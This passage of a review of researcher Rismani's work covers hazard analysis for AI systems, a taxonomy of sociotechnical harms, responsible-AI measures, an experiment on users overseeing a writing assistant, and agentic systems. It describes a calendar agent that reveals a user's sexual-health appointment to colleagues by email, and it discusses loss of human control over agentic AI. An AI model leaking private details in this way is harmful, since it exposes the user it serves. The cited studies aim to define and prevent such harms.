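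PHASE keeps STPA's four steps. The largest change is to the first, where analysts traditionally look for deaths, injuries, and damage to property or the environment. Rismani and colleagues add performance losses, such as wasted time or money, and sociotechnical losses, such as loss of privacy, autonomy or creativity. They advise analysts to find these through published taxonomies of harm, industry regulations and work with affected communities. For the insulin system, the losses include a patient's comfort and autonomy as well as their life.

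They also suggest drawing the boundary of an AI system around data collection and processing, around the development and integration of the model, or around its use. A boundary around the model alone is less useful because developers can choose the data and the architecture but do not directly control what the model learns. PHASE then sorts unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication. An insulin pump malfunctions if it releases too little insulin. A data team makes a poor design decision if it trains the sepsis model on variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion, because the alarm is supposed to come before that suspicion.

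Rismani and her co-authors argue that PHASE helps analysts see problems across a whole system, include social factors, trace a harm to the people who can prevent it, and revise the analysis as the system changes. Tracing harms this way is an advantage over a general list of AI principles. For example, if nobody passes information from a dataset's users back to its makers, a control diagram shows the missing connection and who could supply it.

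The evidence for these benefits comes from the authors' reflections on their own three cases, though they checked the analyses against existing literature and with subject experts. Four graduate students tried an early draft, and their feedback improved the wording. Rismani and her co-authors did not measure whether newcomers find more hazards with PHASE, or whether two analysts would reach similar results. They write that the method still needs adequate expertise and time, although they aim to open it to beginners. They also acknowledge that control and feedback are a poor way to describe collaboration or social influence, and that a company could use a careless analysis to justify an unsafe design.

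### Models without a fixed use

In the 2022 interviews, practitioners asked how either method could work for a large language model, which people use for many different things. Rismani and colleagues agreed that this was a limitation. Both methods assume that the analyst knows who will use a system and where, and an analysis for one setting may be wrong for another. In the later case studies, Rismani dealt with this by choosing a particular use, such as a filmmaker's storyboard.

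More recent work on language models mostly does the same. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used STPA to study engineers working with language models on safety-critical systems, and recommended validation and training. SERC (2025), a US research centre for systems engineering, published reusable hazard scenarios for language models that retrieve documents before answering, including one in which users rely too much or too little on the system.

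*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. It focuses on agents with a single task because a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for anyone to write precise safety requirements. In its example, a calendar agent moves a meeting to make room for a user's appointment at a sexual health clinic, then reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. The calendar and email tools both work correctly, but combining them creates a hazard. From this example, the paper derives a rule that the agent must not email private details to people who are not attending the event, and proposes that separate software enforce it.

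STPA can help a company that builds a product on a general-purpose model, because the company knows roughly what its product is for. The model's developer has a harder task, since it cannot analyse every product its customers might build.

Language models might reduce the work that Martelaro's interviewees complained about, but they also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard analysis tool that uses a language model. One hazard it identifies is a report being emailed before the tool's validation errors are resolved.

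FMEA and STPA have another limitation, even when a system's use is clear. In the interview study, Rismani and her co-authors write that the two methods cannot adequately answer the question "is this a good technology for society?" Their example is software that classifies people by gender. An analyst could make it marginally safer, but this would not settle the objection that the judgement should not be automated at all.

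Hazard analysis can still give a company reasons not to build something. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues suggest that mapping who lacks control could help identify systems that are inherently unsafe or uncontrollable. Such a finding would be a strong argument against an insulin program whose errors nobody could catch in time, but it would not help with gender classification, which critics could oppose even if the developers had complete control.

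## Harms, how to measure them, and the current post

Analysts who use PHASE consult published taxonomies of harm to decide which losses to look for. Rismani had helped compile one in 2022, in a project led by Renee Shelby of Google.

### Five kinds of harm

Many taxonomies of harm already existed, but they often covered one area, such as online abuse, or one type of model, such as language models. They were less useful to a team whose product combined several models. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 papers and other documents to make a broader taxonomy for people who know little about the subject. Rismani is the second of 11 authors. Eight worked at Google, Rismani and Moon were at McGill, and Kathryn Henne was at the Australian National University.

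The group found 85 papers by searching a database of computing research for terms such as "algorithmic harm". It added 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of non-profit and professional organisations, then dropped 38 that did not fit. Two researchers recorded every harm the sources described, and the group stopped looking for sources when new ones added no new themes. It then merged similar entries such as "physical injury" and "physical harm", and sorted the results into five categories with 20 sub-types.

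| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces unjust hierarchies between social groups | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women |
| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from marginalised groups | A recruitment program ranks men's CVs above other people's |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
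| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and control | A woman whose controlling ex-partner keeps appearing near her finds a second person connected to her car's app |
| Social system | A system harms society, its institutions or the environment on a large scale | Bots spread disinformation and make it look as if many people agree with it |

The categories overlap. For example, if speech recognition works badly on a job applicant's video, that quality-of-service harm may keep the applicant from getting the job, which is an allocative harm. Shelby and her co-authors expected this and advised against treating the categories as separate.

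The first three categories were already well established in machine learning research. The group shaped the last two itself, and they cover 134 of the 169 codes the researchers first assigned to harms. As a result, "social system" includes both election interference and data centres' water use. A team that works through only the five headings could easily consider one of these harms and forget the other, so the sub-types are the more useful checklist.

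The taxonomy also shares the gaps in its sources, which were mostly academic, in English and Western in outlook. Shelby and colleagues admit that they left out much of community campaigners' work, and that a list can stop people from imagining harms not on it. They did not test whether developers find more harms with the taxonomy than without it.

### What researchers measure

A team that knows which harms to look for still needs a way to tell whether its system is likely to cause them. *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures from 257 papers published between 2011 and 2023. Each measure is meant to show how well an AI system follows an ethical principle. The 11 principles, which come from Anna Jobin and colleagues' 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines, are fairness, transparency, trust, privacy, non-maleficence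 (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good), responsibility, freedom and autonomy, sustainability, solidarity, and dignity.

To find the papers, the researchers screened 1,618 titles and abstracts and read 593 papers in full. They recorded how each measure works, which part of an AI system it tests, and which of Shelby's five kinds of harm it points to. The dataset is public and comes with an interactive chart. The dataset leaves out AI with a physical body, such as self-driving cars, so it does not cover the robots Rismani began her career with.

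In the companion paper, *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani and colleagues analysed the same 791 measures. Google funded the work, and two of the five authors were at Google Research. They found that about 90% of the measures served just four principles:

| Principle | Measures | Share of all measures | Part they most often test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | The model or its output (87.5%) |
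| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | The model or its output (67.7%) |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | The input data (63.4%) |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | The user's interaction with the output (96.4%) |
| The other seven together | 79 | 10.0% | The user's interaction with the output (62.0%) |

Some measures serve more than one principle, so the rows add up to more than 791. Across the dataset, 57.3% of the measures test the model, 42.6% test its output, 25.4% test the user's interaction with the output, and 16.2% test the data. Very few test a full system, and most of those concern sustainability, such as total energy use.

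Testing one part of a system alone can miss harms that come from how the parts interact. For example, a balanced dataset does not guarantee that a model trained on it will be fair, and an accurate model can be unsafe if its users rely on it too much.

Rismani and her co-authors argue that a measure is more useful if its designers state which hazard it signals and which harm could follow. One of their examples is disparate impact, which compares how often two groups receive a good outcome, such as a loan. Suppose a bank's program approves 50% of applicants from an advantaged group and 30% from a disadvantaged one. The links are then as follows:

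- **Part of the system:** the program's output.
- **Attribute:** how approvals are distributed between the groups.
- **Measure:** the ratio of the two approval rates, 30 divided by 50, or 0.6.
- **Criterion:** a common rule of thumb that the ratio should be at least 0.8.
- **Hazard:** one group systematically receives fewer loans.
- **Harm:** an allocative one, as people lose the opportunities that a loan would have given them.

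The bank needs the criterion to know whether 0.6 is a problem. If it had not also identified the hazard and the harm, it might adjust the program until the ratio reached 0.8 and never ask what happened to the applicants. The ratio does not show whether staff overrule the program, whether rejected applicants find loans elsewhere, or whether approved applicants can afford the repayments.

Most measures in the dataset lack some of these links. Only 213 (26.9%) had an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold. Rismani and her co-authors found no case of anyone tracing a measure of one component to a harm that users then experienced. Apart from some work on energy use and carbon emissions, the papers did not explain how their measures could support long-term monitoring, although many harms build up gradually.

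The researchers found no measures for technology-facilitated violence, such as stalking through an app, or for cultural, political or socio-economic harms. A developer could therefore run many published tests and learn nothing about these harms.

The two papers give a good picture of what computing researchers had proposed by 2023, but they do not show which measures companies use. They also do not rule out that someone has linked measures to real harms, because they cover mainly computing publications, and sociologists or medical researchers may have done such follow-up studies. The counts by type of harm are less certain than the counts by principle. Different harms can share the same measure, so the researchers relied on each paper's description of its purpose. Two of them separately coded the first 100 measures, then Rismani coded most of the rest and consulted a colleague on difficult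 cases.

### Who does this work

Companies need people who can choose measures and decide what to do about the results. To study responsible AI jobs, Rismani and Moon analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 practitioners. Technical researchers were most in demand, with 24 postings, followed by researchers in law, philosophy and social science with 14. Only eight postings were for engineers. Employers advertising for managers mostly wanted a technical degree, but most of the five managers interviewed had studied non-technical subjects such as philosophy or media studies and had largely taught themselves AI ethics. All the postings were in English and came from companies in North America and Europe. The profession was also young at the time, so the study is a poor guide to the jobs available now.

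Rismani has also worked on harms that are difficult to define and measure. In spring 2023, Canada's innovation department commissioned Mila to hold a workshop with experts from several disciplines on the psychological harm and influence of AI systems. The department wanted to know what these terms could mean in the context of Bill C-27, which included a proposed law on AI. Rismani led a review of existing research and the gaps in it. The proposed law died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, according to BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*.

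### Does understanding an AI system help people catch its mistakes?

Many AI products rely on the user to notice errors. Safety engineers generally expect people to do this better if they have an accurate mental model of how the system works and what it can do. Drivers who understand how adaptive cruise control works, for example, are better at overriding it when it does something unsafe.

*From Use to Oversight* (2026) tested whether this also applies to AI writing assistants. Rismani and Moon worked on the experiment with Su Lin Blodgett and Alexandra Olteanu of Microsoft Research in Montreal and Q. Vera Liao of the University of Michigan. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such assistants and randomly split them into two equal groups. One group watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant, and the other watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced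 its suggestions.

Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had programmed it to put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. They expected the group with the fuller explanation to accept fewer of the flawed suggestions and write better letters.

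That group did understand the assistant better, but its letters contained more errors per word, as counted by Grammarly (p < 0.05, moderate effect size, 0.67). It also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them, or how much of the letter they wrote themselves. Two of the researchers also rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant difference.

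Rismani and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the assistant too much because the explanation made it seem more competent, but they present this as only one possible cause. The group with the longer video rated the assistant as easier to use, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several opinions at once.

Other explanations are possible. Sixteen of the 24 people in the short-video group were native English speakers, compared with ten in the other group. The researchers found no sign that this explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but their check did not cover mistakes that people had typed themselves, which Grammarly also counted. The longer video may also have tired people or made them less attentive. Its viewers did worse on a simple question about whether the assistant used AI, a result the researchers attributed to misreading.

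The result may not be very stable either. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions accepted by the group with the fuller explanation contained errors, compared with 22% in the other group. The researchers used this difference to decide how many people they needed for the main experiment. There, the group with the fuller explanation had the higher share of errors, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.084).

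The experiment is still a useful warning against assuming that an explanation will make people more careful. It is weaker evidence that understanding causes carelessness, and it tested only one kind of understanding. Knowing how a program generates a sentence does little to help people spot a misspelling, but knowing which mistakes it tends to make might help a lot. The researchers chose spelling and grammar because people can easily agree on what counts as an error. The results might differ for false or biased suggestions, which would be harder to notice.

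Both groups felt strongly in control of their letters and said in interviews that this was because they could ask for suggestions when they wanted them and reject any they disliked. Rismani and her co-authors therefore argue that designers may help users more by giving them good controls than by explaining the system in depth. The idea is reasonable, but everyone used the same interface, so the experiment did not compare good controls with poor ones. The group with more errors felt just as much in control, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor measure of oversight.

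### Agentic systems and the International AI Safety Report

The writing assistant could not change a letter until a person accepted its suggestion. Other systems act with less supervision, and Rismani's work on them overlaps with a central concern of AI safety research, that people may not be able to control advanced AI. Mila lists *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) among her publications, and her many co-authors on it include the AI safety researcher David Krueger.

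The paper treats agency as a matter of degree. It identifies four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** people give the system a goal without specifying how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** the system affects the world without a person checking each action.
- **Goal-directedness:** the system behaves as if it is pursuing a particular objective.
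- **Long-term planning:** the system makes decisions that build on one another over time.

The writing assistant had little agency in this sense. The automatic insulin system that Rismani analysed with STPA has more, because it pursues a reward and chooses doses without human approval, but its task is narrow. A program given a year to increase a company's profits, and free to place orders and sign contracts, would rank high on all four characteristics.

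Rismani and her co-authors argue that researchers should anticipate the harms of such systems before the systems are widely used. These harms could affect whole societies or take a long time to appear, and would often fall on people who are already marginalised. The paper also addresses the worry that calling a system an agent lets its makers avoid blame. It maintains that people remain responsible for the harm, and uses the word "agency" to emphasise that machine learning systems are "not fully under human control".

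This argument links the work of researchers who study discrimination and other present harms with that of researchers who study loss of control, two groups that often work separately. It also strengthens the case for hazard analysis. If a system can choose its own way to reach a goal, its developers cannot list all its actions in advance, so they have more reason to decide which actions it must never take.

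Mila also lists the *International AI Safety Report 2026* among Rismani's publications, along with two shorter updates published after the 2025 edition. The series summarises the evidence on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for it, and Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, chairs the series. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

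The second update is the closest to Rismani's own research because it covers technical safeguards and risk management. It concludes that how well current safeguards prevent harm is often uncertain. Rismani is one of many people listed on the update. The list does not show which parts she worked on, and the group's conclusions are not evidence of her personal views.

### The current post

In November 2026, Mila's directory listed Rismani as a postdoctoral researcher at McGill, with AI safety and creativity among her topics. Some older web pages still describe her as a doctoral student. The Open Roboethics Institute lists her as its executive director.

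The directory also shows that she has continued to work on both measurement and roboethics. She co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, a paper on how to report AI evaluations, and *Roboethics for Everyone*, which presents a teaching module for schoolchildren and the general public. Rismani and her co-authors tried the module in a workshop where high school students in Montreal discussed how a robot should behave in everyday social dilemmas. They report that the module encouraged critical thinking and did not require advanced technical knowledge.
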